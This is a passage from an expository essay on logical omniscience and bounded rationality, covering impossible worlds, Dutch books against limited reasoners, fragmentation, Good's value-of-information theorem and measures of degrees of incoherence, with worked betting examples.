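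In *Logical omniscience*, Wolfgang Schwarz doubts that open impossible worlds are the right way to describe these failures. He imagines a poor chess player who makes a move that allows checkmate in two. The player knows how every piece moves and would learn nothing new from hearing the winning sequence step by step. If the player had left open an impossible world where the move was safe, perhaps the opponent's bishop couldn't move in that world, or perhaps its move wasn't a threat, but neither description is plausible. Schwarz concludes that the player had the information and failed to put it together.

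Pettigrew can answer that his worlds need no such story. A world only has to assign true or false to each sentence, and in one of them "this move is safe" is true and so are all the facts about the pieces. These assignments are enough to determine which bets the player may reasonably accept. They don't explain why the player could combine two or three of those facts but not seven or eight.

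## Is there a stable standard between knowing all logic and knowing none?

A standard that requires all of someone's credences to respect every obvious entailment also requires them to respect some that are far from obvious. This is because long proofs consist of obvious steps, and anyone who loses no confidence at any step loses none over the whole proof. *Ignorance with(out) Grasping* (2026) describes solving the problem of logical omniscience as finding the right balance between idealization and the abilities of the agents in the model. That balance is hard to find because requiring even a little logical ability seems to require all of it.

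### A proof in four steps

In a certain village, everyone loves anyone who loves somebody. Call this the rule. If Ann loves Ben, it follows that Cal loves Dee, whichever villagers Cal and Dee may be. Few people see this immediately, but the proof is short:

1. The rule holds, and Ann loves Ben.
2. The rule holds, and everyone loves Ann.
3. The rule holds, and Dee loves Ann.
4. The rule holds, and everyone loves Dee.
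5. Cal loves Dee.

Someone who hasn't seen the proof might have credence 0.9 in line 1 and only 0.2 in line 5. A bookmaker can sell them a $1 ticket on line 1 for 90 cents and buy one on line 5 from them for 20 cents, and they lose at least 70 cents. Excusing this loss while condemning the obvious mistakes is harder than it looks. Each line follows from the one before it, so a person who respects every step has credences that never fall from one line to the next:

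c(1) ≤ c(2) ≤ c(3) ≤ c(4) ≤ c(5).

Their credence in line 5 must then be at least 0.9. Elga and Rayo (2021) use this argument in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience* to show that a single set of credences can't respect all the obvious entailments and only those. If someone's credence falls from 0.9 to 0.2 over the four steps, it must fall by at least 0.175 in one of them, so a bookmaker who bets only on neighboring lines can still make a sure profit.

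Adding logically impossible worlds doesn't help by itself. In *Bayesianism for non-ideal agents*, Skipper and Bjerring consider a world where line 1 of a proof is true and line 5 is not. Somewhere between them, that world must break a simple rule. If we exclude every world that breaks a simple rule, we exclude this one too, and only worlds that respect every proof remain. If we instead let the worlds obey a logic weaker than classical logic, people would have to know everything that follows in that logic, which is also beyond them.

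A standard that requires no inferences at all would allow a person who fully understands "and" to have credence 0.6 in "it is sunny and windy" and 0.5 in "it is sunny".

The argument assumes that the person has a credence in every line of the proof, that a single set of credences covers all the lines, and that the person must respect each step before doing any reasoning. It also assumes that respecting a step means losing no confidence at all. Philosophers have tried dropping each assumption.

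### Leaving out the middle lines

In 2004 Haim Gaifman proposed that credences need to be coherent only over a limited set of sentences that changes with the problem at hand. If the set contains lines 1 and 5 but not the lines between them, credences of 0.9 in line 1 and 0.2 in line 5 are acceptable, because no simple step connects the two. Once the person adds the three middle lines, the credence in line 5 must be at least as high as the credence in line 1, even though the person has learned nothing new about the village.

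*Rates of Incoherence and IP Theory (again!)* (Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane, 2019) explains that Gaifman restricts the rules of inference so that logically equivalent sentences don't automatically get the same probability. Garber instead uses small languages, but still requires certainty in every tautology they can express. A Dutch book counts against Gaifman's reasoner only if the restricted rules are enough to show that the loss is certain.

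Statements of pure arithmetic can then have probabilities relative to a set of sentences. Suppose n is a specific number of about a hundred digits. On the standard theory, the only coherent credences in "n is prime" are 0 and 1. But roughly one in 230 numbers of this size is prime, so someone who knows nothing else about n could reasonably have credence 1/230. If they then notice that n is odd, they should double that credence, since every large prime is odd. Both credences are coherent as long as the set leaves out the calculations that would show whether n is prime.

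The theory still forbids some arithmetical mistakes. Suppose the set includes "n is divisible by 3", along with the fact that no number this large is both prime and divisible by 3. Credences of 0.8 in "n is prime" and 0.5 in "n is divisible by 3" then lead to a sure loss, because the person will pay $1.30 for two tickets, at most one of which can pay $1. But a credence of 0.8 in "n is prime" is allowed even if n is the product of two fifty-digit primes, as long as the multiplication is not in the set.

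On this view, the context determines which sentences are in the set, and therefore what counts as obvious. Seidenfeld and colleagues object that the restricted rules are still too strict, since an ordinary person's reasoning need not follow any such rules. They also complain that Gaifman, like Garber and Hacking, doesn't explain how someone should use the modified probabilities to make decisions.

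They make the same complaints about a much older idea of de Finetti's. De Finetti let people set prices on any quantity, not just on the truth of a sentence, and held that these prices commit a person only to prices on linear combinations of the same quantities. For example, someone who prices a $1 ticket on rain on Saturday at 60 cents and one on rain on Sunday at 50 cents is committed to a price of $1.10 for a ticket that pays $1 for each rainy day of the weekend. They aren't committed to any price for a $1 ticket on rain on both days. Any price from 10 to 50 cents would be coherent, and they may also decline to name one.

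If they choose 30 cents for "rain on both days", they are committed to 80 cents for "rain on at least one day", because the two tickets together pay $1 for each rainy day. If they price the second ticket at 70 cents instead, a bookmaker can buy both tickets from them for $1.00 and sell them a ticket that pays $1 for each rainy day for $1.10.

De Finetti's rule allows people to have no opinion about complicated sentences, but the opinions they do have must still be coherent. In the village, nobody needs a credence in lines 2, 3 and 4, but credences of 0.9 in line 1 and 0.2 in line 5 are still incoherent, because a set of bets counts as a Dutch book if it loses money in every logically possible world. The rule doesn't help with the digits of π either. The sixth decimal digit is 2, so, as Seidenfeld and colleagues point out, the only coherent price for a ticket that pays as many dollars as that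 digit is $2. A person who can't remember the digit and offers $4.50, the average of the digits from 0 to 9, is certain to lose $2.50. The rule applies whether or not the answer is obvious, so a limited reasoner may have no opinion about it but can't coherently be unsure.

### Credences after a few steps of reasoning

Skipper and Bjerring think that a restricted language does not account for the main reason people fall short of omniscience, which is that they have limited resources for reasoning in whatever language they use. Their solution describes the credences a person could reach by reasoning, and places no logical requirements on the person's present credences.

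They choose a set of inference rules and a number n, the number of steps the person can take. One sentence n-entails another if the person can get from the first to the second in at most n steps. Unlike ordinary entailment, n-entailment isn't transitive. In the village example, with n = 2, line 1 n-entails line 3 and line 3 n-entails line 5, but line 1 does not n-entail line 5. The person therefore no longer has to accept the proof's conclusion.

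Any inconsistent or incomplete set of sentences counts as an impossible world, and a person's credence in a sentence is the total weight of the worlds that contain it. To reason for n steps, the person may add to each impossible world any sentences that can be derived from its contents in n steps, while the weights stay the same. Skipper and Bjerring prove that if B can be derived from A in n steps, then n steps of reasoning can leave the person with a credence in B at least as high as their original credence in A. The person can also become certain of any sentence that can be derived in n steps from no premises.

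Here is how this works for someone whose credences in lines 1 and 5 are 0.9 and 0.2:

| Weight | World before reasoning | What four steps can add |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Line 1; Cal loves Dee | Lines 2 to 4 |
| 0.7 | Line 1; Cal does not love Dee | Lines 2 to 4; Cal loves Dee |
| 0.1 | Cal does not love Dee | Nothing about these lines |

After four steps, the credence in "Cal loves Dee" has risen from 0.2 to 0.9, as the theorem implies. But the credence in "Cal does not love Dee" is still 0.8, because the second world now contains both sentences. On these definitions, reasoning only adds sentences to worlds, so it can raise a credence but not lower it. The person would now pay $1.70 for two tickets, only one of which can pay $1.

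A natural repair is to discard a world once the reasoner finds a contradiction in it and scale up the remaining weights, as Pettigrew does when a person rules out worlds. The credences then become 2/3 in "Cal loves Dee" and 1/3 in its negation. Confidence in line 1 also falls, from 0.9 to 2/3, which is reasonable for someone who has just found that the village's rule conflicts with what they thought about Cal.

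The theory must also define conditional credence differently. The usual formula, P(A and B)/P(B), fails because an impossible world can contain A and B without containing "A and B". Skipper and Bjerring instead divide the weight of the worlds that contain both A and B by the weight of those that contain B, which preserves Bayes' theorem.

On this account, no Dutch book against a person's present credences shows that the person is irrational. Even a credence of 0.6 in "sunny and windy" and 0.5 in "sunny" is permissible. The theory implies only that someone who can take one step of reasoning could correct this mistake, and that someone who can take three steps could not yet get from line 1 to line 5. The philosophers Berto and Jago objected in 2019 that this describes what people can infer, not what they should infer. Skipper and Bjerring reply that if nobody has a duty to do the impossible,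 what a person can infer at least limits what we may demand of them. They doubt that a formal theory should go further, since a person who drew every inference within reach would fill their mind with trivialities.

This is a fair reply to the demand that people draw every easy inference, but clutter isn't the problem in the "sunny and windy" case, because the person already has both credences and they conflict. Skipper and Bjerring avoid omniscience, but they leave out the requirement that made an intermediate standard attractive.

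Counting steps also does not measure how hard a proof is to discover. The village proof has only four steps, but it is hard to find because a person starting from line 1 could make many other inferences. With ten choices at each line, there are 10,000 sequences of four steps. Following a written proof takes far less ability than discovering it. Skipper and Bjerring say that their measure is only illustrative and that time or neural activity could replace it. They also leave the choice of rules open. Whether an inference is within reach therefore depends on n, the number of steps the person can take, and on the inference's form, which determines how many steps it requires. It also depends on the occasion, since someone who can take only two steps at a time may reach line 3 today and line 5 tomorrow.

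### Several sets of credences in one mind

Elga and Rayo raise a difficulty for any theory that gives equivalent sentences different credences. Suppose you must press a piano key with a finger of your left hand, and you are considering the ring finger. You could describe this option as "use the second finger from the left" or "use the fourth finger from the right". If your credences depend on which description you use, the same action may have two expected values, and the theory needs a principled way to choose between them.

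Elga and Rayo's own theory gives each person several sets of credences, each of them coherent. They imagine two people who both know how to spell "dreamt" and are looking for a six-letter English word that ends in MT. Only one finds it. The other has the information when writing an essay, or when asked whether "dreamt" ends in MT, but not when looking at the blanks. Elga and Rayo represent such a person with an access table, which lists conditions the person may be in and gives a separate probability function for each. In any condition, the rational choice is the one with the highest expected value according to that condition's probabilities.

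The possible worlds in this theory are all consistent, but words can work differently in them. In some, the sentence "it is sunny and windy" is true although "it is sunny" is not, because people there use "and" in an unusual way. A person who is unsure about logic has not ruled out all such worlds. Elga and Rayo require only that, in each condition, the person is certain that "and", "or" and "not" work normally when applied to the sentences they are attending to.

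This forbids the mistake about the weather. If you are attending to "it is sunny" and "it is windy", your credence in "it is sunny and windy" can't be higher than your credence in either. The village proof no longer causes a collapse, because the person can respect each step while attending to it without respecting all the steps in any one condition.

As an example of what the theory permits, Elga and Rayo have Professor Moriarty arrange for someone to offer Dr. Watson a bet on this sentence, where S means "it is sunny" and W means "it is windy":

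((S and not W) or S) and (not (W and S) and ((S and W) or W)).

The first half of the sentence is true only if it is sunny, and the second only if it is windy and not sunny, so the whole sentence is a contradiction. The bet costs £5 and pays £100 if the sentence is true. In Elga and Rayo's model, Watson initially treats every sentence as though a fair coin had decided its truth, and then excludes worlds where the logical words don't follow their usual rules for the sentences he is attending to. If he is attending to at most four sentences, and these don't include every part of the long one, his credence in it is at least 1/16. The expected payout is then at least £6.25, so if Watson had to decide at once, taking the bet would be better than refusing it, even though it is guaranteed to lose him £5.

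If Watson has time, he can attend to the parts one by one. Each step makes a little logical information available, and every probability function in his table reflects it from then on. By the end they all give the sentence probability 0, so he declines the bet.

A Dutch book therefore counts against someone if, in a single condition, it uses sentences they are attending to or simple compounds of these. Conflicts between conditions are allowed. Fleisher (2021), in *Fragmentation and Old Evidence*, recalls that the philosopher David Lewis once believed that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east–west, that the nearby railroad ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel. If Lewis paid 90 cents for a $1 ticket on each belief, he would spend $2.70 and get back at most $2. On Elga and Rayo's account, he could still be locally coherent as long as he never attended to all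 three beliefs together.

What counts as "obvious" here depends mainly on context, but Elga and Rayo admit that their simple rule is sometimes too demanding. Dogramaci gave them the example of a poker player about to be dealt a card from a full deck. The player has credence 4/52 that it is an ace, 13/52 that it is a heart and 1/52 that it is both. The rule requires credence of exactly 16/52 that it is an ace or a heart, though we would often excuse a player who got this slightly wrong. Elga and Rayo reply that a realistic account of obviousness would have to fit the person's abilities, and that different purposes call for different standards. They expect the details for humans to be too messy for a concise formula.

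Bjerring and Tang (2023), in *Fragmentation, metalinguistic ignorance, and logical omniscience*, argue that each fragment of the mind is still logically omniscient. A fragment is a set of consistent possible worlds, so if it contains the premises of a proof and all the rules the proof uses, the conclusion is true in every world of that fragment, however long the proof is. Elga and Rayo must therefore hold that no ordinary person ever has the premises and the general rules available together.

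This is hard to believe of a logic teacher who writes some axioms on the board and states modus ponens in full generality. (Robert Stalnaker, whose work inspired the theory, saw a similar difficulty and appealed to fragmentation to avoid it.) Elga and Rayo's model gives people only the instances of a rule that concern sentences they are attending to, which blocks the argument. But the teacher seems to know the general rule as well as its instances, and can have it in mind along with the axioms. The theory works better for someone like Watson, who can't take in a long sentence all at once, than for someone who has every premise in view but doesn't know how to combine them.

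### Smaller books and small losses

A newer proposal, from Dragonevskiy's *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026), counts only Dutch books that use at most k sentences, connected by a recognized rule of inference, and that make more than some small profit ε. Dragonevskiy proposes this as a graded definition of understanding for language models, but it applies to any set of credences.

Suppose three finalists are competing for one job and you give each a credence of 0.5. A book on two of them can't guarantee you a loss, because the two tickets cost $1 and may pay $1. A book on all three guarantees a loss of at least 50 cents, since you pay $1.50 and get back at most $1. If books are limited to two sentences, your credences are therefore acceptable, but credences of 0.6 in each of two finalists are not. For any fixed limit k, a computer can check all the permitted books in a time that grows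 only as a power of the number of sentences, while checking full coherence is NP-complete. With a similar aim, *A Logic-based Tractable Approximation of Probability* (2022) approximates probability with a hierarchy of "depth-bounded" belief functions, which are practical to compute under certain restrictions.

Limiting the size of books does not by itself stop the collapse. Each step in the village proof involves only two sentences, so someone who has a credence in every line and respects each step exactly must still be at least as confident in line 5 as in line 1. A small tolerance at each step does make a difference. Dragonevskiy generalizes a theorem of the philosopher Ernest Adams about how uncertainty accumulates. Suppose each step of a proof uses the previous line and at most m further premises, each with credence at least 1 − ε, and the person may fall short of what the step requires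 by at most δ. (Here ε measures doubt about the premises, not the bookmaker's profit.) After n steps,

1 − c(conclusion) ≤ 1 − c(starting line) + n(mε + δ).

If each step of a proof adds one premise of credence 0.99 and has a tolerance of 0.01, a person who is certain of the starting line may have a credence as low as 0.8 in the conclusion after ten steps. After fifty steps, the formula allows any credence.

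This standard lies between the two extremes because it demands less as proofs get longer. In the village, a tolerance of 0.01 at each of the four steps would allow confidence to fall from 0.9 to 0.86, but not to 0.2. The number and form of the steps determine what counts as obvious for everyone, so the standard makes no allowance for short proofs that are hard to find. It applies only if the person has credences in the intermediate lines, or the bookmaker can ask for them. It also excuses a small mistake in even the simplest inference. Someone with credence 0.51 in "sunny and windy" and 0.50 in "sunny" would pass, although the conflict is as easy to see as it would be with 0.6 and 0.5.

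## When is it irrational not to work something out?

It is irrational not to work something out when a person can expect the answer to be worth more than the effort of finding it. This is the second half of Hacking's reply to Savage. In the first half, he argued that people aren't incoherent just because they haven't noticed a logical connection. That defense also covers people who never bother to reason, but Hacking can still criticize them for deciding badly about whether to think.

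### Comparing two products

Hacking describes a man who has to compare two products of five-digit binary numbers. He has credence 0.2 that the products are equal, 0.4 that the first is larger and 0.4 that the second is larger. A correct answer pays $4 if the products are equal and $2 if they are not.

| | Equal (0.2) | First larger (0.4) | Second larger (0.4) | Expected payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
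| Guess "equal" | $4 | 0 | 0 | $0.80 |
| Guess "first larger" | 0 | $2 | 0 | $0.80 |
| Guess "second larger" | 0 | 0 | $2 | $0.80 |
| Calculate, then answer | $4 | $2 | $2 | $2.40 |

Before costs, calculating is worth $1.60 more than guessing. If each step costs the man 25 cents in effort, he should be willing to take six steps, which cost $1.50, but not seven, which cost $1.75.

A logically omniscient person would gain nothing from calculating a digit of π, because he would already know it. This was Savage's difficulty with the example. Hacking's theory avoids this difficulty by allowing the person to be unsure what the digit is.

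Hacking compares this man to a stranger guessing about stops on the London Underground. Suppose the stranger has to say which of two journeys has more stops, with the same credences and prizes as the man, and can look up the answer for 25 cents a step. The stranger should also take six steps but not seven. London could have built its railway differently, while the products could not have been different, but this doesn't affect what either person should do.

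### Free information

The general principle behind both cases is a theorem, published by the statistician I. J. Good in 1967, that free information never lowers the expected value of a decision. Skyrms reports in *The Value of Knowledge* that Savage had proved a version by 1954, and that Ramsey had sketched one in two unpublished manuscript pages in the 1920s.

Suppose you have to choose one of several acts, and can first learn which of the answers e₁, e₂, … to some question is true. Let V(A | e) be the expected value of act A given answer e. If you choose now, you must pick a single act for all the answers, so the most you can expect is

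max over A of Σ P(e) · V(A | e), summing over the answers e.

If you learn the answer first, you can pick the best act for each one, and you can expect

Σ P(e) · max over A of V(A | e).

For each answer, the best act given that answer is at least as good as any act you could have picked in advance. Each term in the second sum is therefore at least as large as the matching term in the first, so the second sum is at least as large as the first. The sums are equal only if one act is best whichever answer you might get. In the man's case, no single guess is right for every answer, so he gains by finding out.

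The proof needs several assumptions, and the theorem can fail without them:

- Knowing the answer must not change how good the outcomes are. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, gives the example of someone choosing between a crime novel and a biography. A plot summary is free, but it would spoil the novel.
- Finding out must not change the options. Skyrms recalls an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry, and lights it to make sure that it is.
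- Whether you look must not be evidence about the facts that matter. In another of Schwarz's examples, a reliable predictor has put $1 in a black box if they expected you to check the weather before choosing a box, and $2 in a white box if they did not. You think each equally likely. If you don't look, you take the white box and expect $1. If you do, you become confident that the dollar is in the black box and take that one, but before looking you expect this to earn only 50 cents.
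- You must be certain that you will update correctly on what you learn and then choose the best act.

*Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) mentions that information can also do harm when other people respond to the fact that you have acquired it, an effect the economist Jack Hirshleifer described in 1971.

The last assumption on the list is the most doubtful for reasoning, because people make mistakes. Suppose the man knows that his multiplication gives the right comparison only 70% of the time, and that the two wrong answers are equally likely. He should still go by the result, but he can now expect only 0.7 × $2.40 = $1.68. That is 88 cents more than he can expect from guessing, enough to pay for three steps but not four.

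Thinking may also change a person's credences without making them certain of anything. Skyrms shows that Good's theorem still holds if the person's credences satisfy what he calls condition M, a version of the Reflection principle, which requires people to defer to their future credences. Suppose a student has credence 0.5 in Peirce's Law and expects that checking two rows of the truth table will leave them at either 0.8 or 0. To satisfy condition M, they must give a probability of 0.625 to ending up at 0.8, because 0.625 × 0.8 = 0.5.

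Condition M fails when people expect a change of mind to lead them into error. Ulysses believed that the sirens' song would stop him thinking the rocks were dangerous, so he made sure he couldn't act on what he would then believe. Someone who expects a clever speaker to talk them into a fallacy has a similar reason not to listen, even if listening takes no time or effort.

### When does ignorance deserve criticism?

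Pettigrew uses Good's theorem to explain when logical ignorance is irrational. He applies the theorem to personally possible worlds, so that a logical discovery has value in the same way as an observation. A person ought to do a piece of reasoning whenever the utility they lose by doing it is less than the utility they expect to gain by deciding after the reasoning instead of before it.

This standard depends on the person as well as the theorem. Pettigrew has taught classical logic for years, so he could confirm with almost no effort that "not both A and B" is equivalent to "not A or not B", and he would be irrational to doubt it. A first-year student might reasonably remain unsure, because the derivation would take them much more effort. The standard doesn't require us to decide which inferences are obvious or how many steps a person can take.

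The answer also depends on what is at stake. Someone who will never bet on Peirce's Law, or use it, gains no money from checking it. Pettigrew therefore adds a version of the theorem for accuracy, which implies that people can expect learning something to bring their credences closer to the truth. The man comparing products expects his three credences to have a total squared error of 0.64 before he calculates, and zero afterwards. If he would pay $1 to reduce that error by 1, then two steps are worth taking even without a prize. But the theory doesn't specify how much he should pay for accuracy.

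A person whose credences don't fix the weights of the open worlds raises another problem. Take someone with credences of 0.6 in A, 0.3 in B and 0.5 in C, who hasn't noticed that C is "A or B". They can buy a $1 ticket on A for 50 cents, and expect to gain 10 cents by doing so. The two sets of weights given earlier for these credences disagree about whether they should first examine the form of C:

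| | First set of weights | Second set of weights |
|---|---|---|
| Credence in A if C is "A or B" | 0.25 | 1 |
| Credence in A if it is not | 0.83 | 0.56 |
| Best plan after finding out | Buy only if it is not | Buy either way |
| Expected gain with that plan | 20 cents | 10 cents |

On the first set, finding out is worth 10 cents, and on the second it is worth nothing. Pettigrew holds that a person must reason only if doing so is better on every possible set of weights, so this person has no duty to spend even a cent. He also says the theorem holds relative to any set of weights, but this is true only if the person's plan for learning fits those weights. The plan that suits the first set would gain only 5 cents when judged by the second, so even free information would look harmful. Pettigrew's standard for when a person must reason is most lenient toward the people it was meant to criticize,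 because the less a person has thought about how sentences are related, the more sets of weights are possible, and the harder it is for reasoning to be better on all of them.

### Reasoners with unlimited computing power

For an agent with no limits on computing or memory, r is zero for every piece of logic. Pettigrew concludes that this agent ought to be logically omniscient but need not know every empirical fact, because observations still take time and effort. The philosopher Declan Smithies had defended the same asymmetry on different grounds.

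The argument requires the accuracy version of the theorem, since many logical truths will never affect a decision. It also requires the agent to learn all of logic at once. Skyrms imagines someone who can always get more free information before acting. Each delay looks worthwhile, but someone who always waited for more would never act. The agent must therefore be able to finish infinitely many pieces of reasoning before the decision is due. Skyrms shows that learning keeps its value for such an agent. But the agent must be more than a very fast computer, because by Church's theorem no program can determine, for every sentence, whether it is a logical truth.

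### Deciding whether to think

Deciding whether to calculate also takes thought. If the man should consider whether multiplying is worth the effort, perhaps he should first consider whether that question is worth the effort, and so on without end.

Hacking's approach stops this regress by letting people act on the credences they already have. The man has some idea of how long the multiplication will take and how much he might win, so he can start multiplying, or guess, without working out anything else. The lecture notes *Bounded Rationality* make the related, more general point that the expected utility principle specifies which act a person should choose, but doesn't require them to calculate the value of every option first.

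The man's best choice may be one that he has no time to justify. If the multiplication takes six steps, starting at once is worth $2.40 − $1.50 = 90 cents, and guessing at once is worth 80 cents. If he first spends a step deciding between them, he can expect at most 65 cents, so he does best to multiply without working out that he should.

The man also can't judge a long calculation one step at a time. Suppose the multiplication takes seven steps, he learns nothing until the last, and the answer is worth six steps of work but not seven. The calculation isn't worth starting, but if he has already taken one step, it is worth finishing. Skyrms concludes that a Bayesian should evaluate a whole strategy for deliberating, including the chance that it never produces a decision.

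Economists have tried to include every level of thinking in a single model. Lipman (1991), in *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, discusses someone who can take either $100 or an amount given by a complicated function, for example nothing if a certain 500-digit number is prime and $200 otherwise. Before choosing, the person could compute the function, look for a better method of computing it, or buy a book of methods. Each level adds options for reducing uncertainty, but the person is uncertain about those options too.

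Combining all the finite levels is generally not enough, because a person might use a strategy that draws on computations from all of them and so belongs to none of them. Lipman therefore continues the sequence beyond the finite levels. He proves that if there is a limit on how much a single computation can reveal, the sequence eventually reaches a point where the model includes every way to reduce the person's uncertainty and all their uncertainty about each option. The person then chooses whatever seems best to them. This shows that a theory of limited rationality can assume optimal choice without contradicting itself.

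In *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality*, Thorstad (2022) objects that such long hierarchies have little to do with the problems people face. The effort needed to solve each level rises quickly, while the benefit soon shrinks. Lipman can reply that only the economist has to go through the sequence. That reply is fair for a model that predicts behavior, but it is less useful to someone who wants to know when to stop thinking.

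Thorstad prefers to judge an action, the reasoning behind it, and the decision to reason that way separately. He uses a well-known puzzle that asks for the price of a ball, given that a bat and the ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many intelligent people answer 10 cents, but the ball costs 5. They often sense that they might be wrong, but checking every quick answer would take too much effort. Thorstad thinks their answer and the reasoning behind it are irrational, but their decision to reason that way is rational.

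This usefully corrects the idea that a good decision about how much to think excuses whatever comes of it. But to judge the man's final answer by its expected value, we still have to choose whose probabilities to use. The three guesses are equally good by his own credences, but only one has any value by the credences of someone who has done the multiplication.

### Can bad credences tell you when to think?

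The same problem affects the decision to calculate, because the man estimates the benefit with the credences that the calculation is supposed to improve. If those credences conflict, the estimate may depend on how he describes the problem. Suppose he also has credence 0.5 that the products are unequal, because he hasn't added his two credences of 0.4. If he considers the three possible results separately, calculating is worth $2.40, which is $1.60 more than guessing. If he considers only "equal" and "unequal", it is worth 0.2 × $4 + 0.5 × $2 = $1.80, which is $1.00 more than guessing. A calculation that costs $1.50 is therefore worth doing only if he considers the three results separately.

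Removing the conflict doesn't guarantee a good estimate. Suppose another man has credence 0.98 that the first product is larger, and 0.01 in each of the other results. His credences are coherent, and he expects $1.96 from guessing and $2.02 from calculating, before paying for any steps. Even one step costs 25 cents, so he won't calculate to gain 6 cents. If the products are equal, he misses a $4 prize that six steps would have won him, because his mistaken confidence kept him from checking. Lipman accepts that people's perceptions may be "totally inaccurate", and assumes only that they choose what looks best to them.

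Under Pettigrew's standard, it isn't irrational for this man not to calculate, because the standard measures the gain from calculating by his own credences. An observer who knew his hunches about multiplication were right only half the time would advise him to check. He could learn this himself by keeping a record of his guesses, which is ordinary factual evidence and takes no skill in logic. But keeping a record won't seem worth the trouble to him unless he already suspects his hunches are unreliable.

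## Should full coherence stay the ideal, with departures from it measured?

Full coherence can remain the ideal even though nobody achieves it, provided we can measure how far someone falls short and explain why being closer is better. We can use this ideal to fault the man who was 98% confident that the first product was larger, even though by his own credences checking wasn't worth even 25 cents. If the products are equal, a fully coherent person would have given that claim credence 0 instead of 0.98.

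### An ideal that nobody meets

The philosophers Declan Smithies, David Christensen and William Talbott have defended logical omniscience as an ideal. Smithies distinguishes ideal standards of rationality from ordinary ones, which make allowances for human abilities. A student who doubts a difficult theorem may be doing as well as anyone could ask by the ordinary standards, but her credences could still be closer to the ideal. Christensen denies that an ideal must be attainable. A chess move can be a blunder even if no human player could have found the reply that refutes it.

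Christensen also found a difficulty for the ideal of full coherence. Suppose someone proves a theorem, then learns that they may have taken a drug that causes subtle mistakes in reasoning. It seems sensible for them to become less confident in the theorem, although full coherence requires certainty in logical truths. Christensen thinks this might apply even to a reasoner who never makes mistakes. Smithies holds that an ideal reasoner would remain certain.

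A more practical objection is that an unreachable ideal gives a limited reasoner no guidance. Telling a student halfway through the truth table for Peirce's Law that the ideal credence in every tautology is 1 doesn't help, because the student doesn't yet know that the formula is a tautology.

The philosopher Lyle Zynda answered by comparing coherence to the specification for a perfect cylinder. No machinist can make one, but we can still use the specification to judge which of two imperfect parts is better. For coherence to play the same role, we need a way to compare how incoherent two people are, and a reason to think that the one closer to coherence is better off.

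### Dividing the loss by the stakes

The statisticians and philosophers Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane proposed a measure of incoherence around 1999. As Seidenfeld and colleagues point out, rounding coherent credences to either ten decimal places or two can make them incoherent, but it would be odd to call the results equally defective.

The size of the loss is no use by itself, because a bookmaker who can take 5 cents from someone can take $5 by multiplying every bet by a hundred. The degree of incoherence is therefore the largest loss the bookmaker can force, divided by some measure of the amount at stake. If a person buys a $1 ticket for 60 cents, the person could lose 60 cents, the bookmaker could lose 40 cents, and the stake is $1. This suggests several divisors:

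- the most the person could lose on each bet, added up over all the bets
- the most the bookmaker could lose on each bet, added up in the same way
- the total of the stakes
- the largest single stake

These measures can rank the same people differently. Suppose exactly one of three candidates will get a job. Ana's credences that each candidate will get it are 0.6, 0.7 and 0.2, and Ben's are 0.7, 0.7 and 0. The table shows the highest degree of incoherence a bookmaker can achieve against Ana and against Ben.

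| Divisor | Ana | Ben | More incoherent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person's possible losses | 0.50/1.50 = 0.33 | 0.40/1.40 = 0.29 | Ana |
| Bookmaker's possible losses | 0.30/0.70 = 0.43 | 0.40/0.60 = 0.67 | Ben |
| Total stakes | 0.50/3 = 0.17 | 0.40/2 = 0.20 | Ben |
| Largest stake | 0.50/1 = 0.50 | 0.40/1 = 0.40 | Ana |

Ana's credences come from an example by Seidenfeld and colleagues. In the second row, the bookmaker sells Ana tickets on only the first two candidates. A third ticket would raise the guaranteed profit by 20 cents but also add 80 cents to what the bookmaker could lose.

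For ignorance of logic, Seidenfeld and colleagues divide the sure loss by the total stakes. Dividing by the most the person could lose works badly here. Someone who sells a ticket that pays $1 if a tautology is true for 99 cents is certain to lose 1 cent, which is also the most they could lose, so their degree of incoherence is 1. It would also be 1 if they sold the ticket for 10 cents. Dividing by the stake gives 0.01 for the first price and 0.9 for the second.

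### The forced loss is a distance

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, show that this measure is also a distance from coherence. If the stakes total at most $1, the largest loss the bookmaker can force, in dollars, equals the smallest amount d such that changing each credence by at most d can make them coherent.

To see why, let b(X) be the number of $1 tickets on X that the bookmaker buys from the person, with sales counted as negative. In world w, the bookmaker's profit is the sum of b(X) · (w(X) − c(X)) over all the sentences.

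1. For any given bets, the bookmaker's lowest profit in any world is also the lowest average profit under any weighting of the worlds, since an average can't be lower than everything it averages. By de Finetti's theorem, the weighted averages of the worlds are the coherent credences p. The guaranteed profit is therefore the minimum, over all coherent p, of Σ b(X) · (p(X) − c(X)).
2. The bookmaker chooses the bets that make this minimum as large as possible. The minimax theorem, a standard result in game theory, implies that the answer is the same if we choose p second or first. We can therefore pick p first, to make the bookmaker's best result as small as possible.
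3. Once p is fixed, the bookmaker's best result comes from putting the whole dollar on the sentence where p and c differ most, and it equals that difference.

Hence

largest forced loss = min over coherent p of max over X of |p(X) − c(X)|.

Suppose someone has credence 0.6 in A and 0.5 in "not A". A bookmaker sells them two tickets, one that pays 50 cents if A is true and one that pays 50 cents if it is false, for 30 and 25 cents. They pay 55 cents and get back 50, so they lose 5 cents on total stakes of $1. The nearest coherent credences are 0.55 and 0.45, which change each credence by 0.05. A smaller change wouldn't be enough, because the two credences add up to 1.1 and at least one must fall by at least 0.05 to bring the sum to 1.

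The result also implies that rounding to two decimal places can't produce a degree of incoherence above 0.005, because it moves no credence by more than 0.005.

De Bona and Staffel (2021), in *Updating Incoherent Credences*, explain that when the limit is $1 on each stake, the largest forced loss instead equals the smallest total change to the credences that would make them coherent. In the example this is 0.10, which the bookmaker achieves by selling a $1 ticket on each sentence.

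The choice between limiting the total stakes and limiting each stake separately matters for someone with many credences. Suppose a person makes the same mistake about ten unrelated questions, with credence 0.6 in each answer and 0.5 in its negation. If the total stakes are limited, the degree of incoherence is 0.05, the same as for one mistake, and it stays at 0.05 if the person corrects nine of the ten. If each stake is limited separately, the degree is 1.0, and every correction reduces it by 0.1. Julia Staffel prefers this second measure, which reflects partial improvement. But it also grows with the number of opinions, so someone with thousands of slightly rounded credences can score worse than someone with one glaring contradiction.

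### Reasoning from incoherent credences

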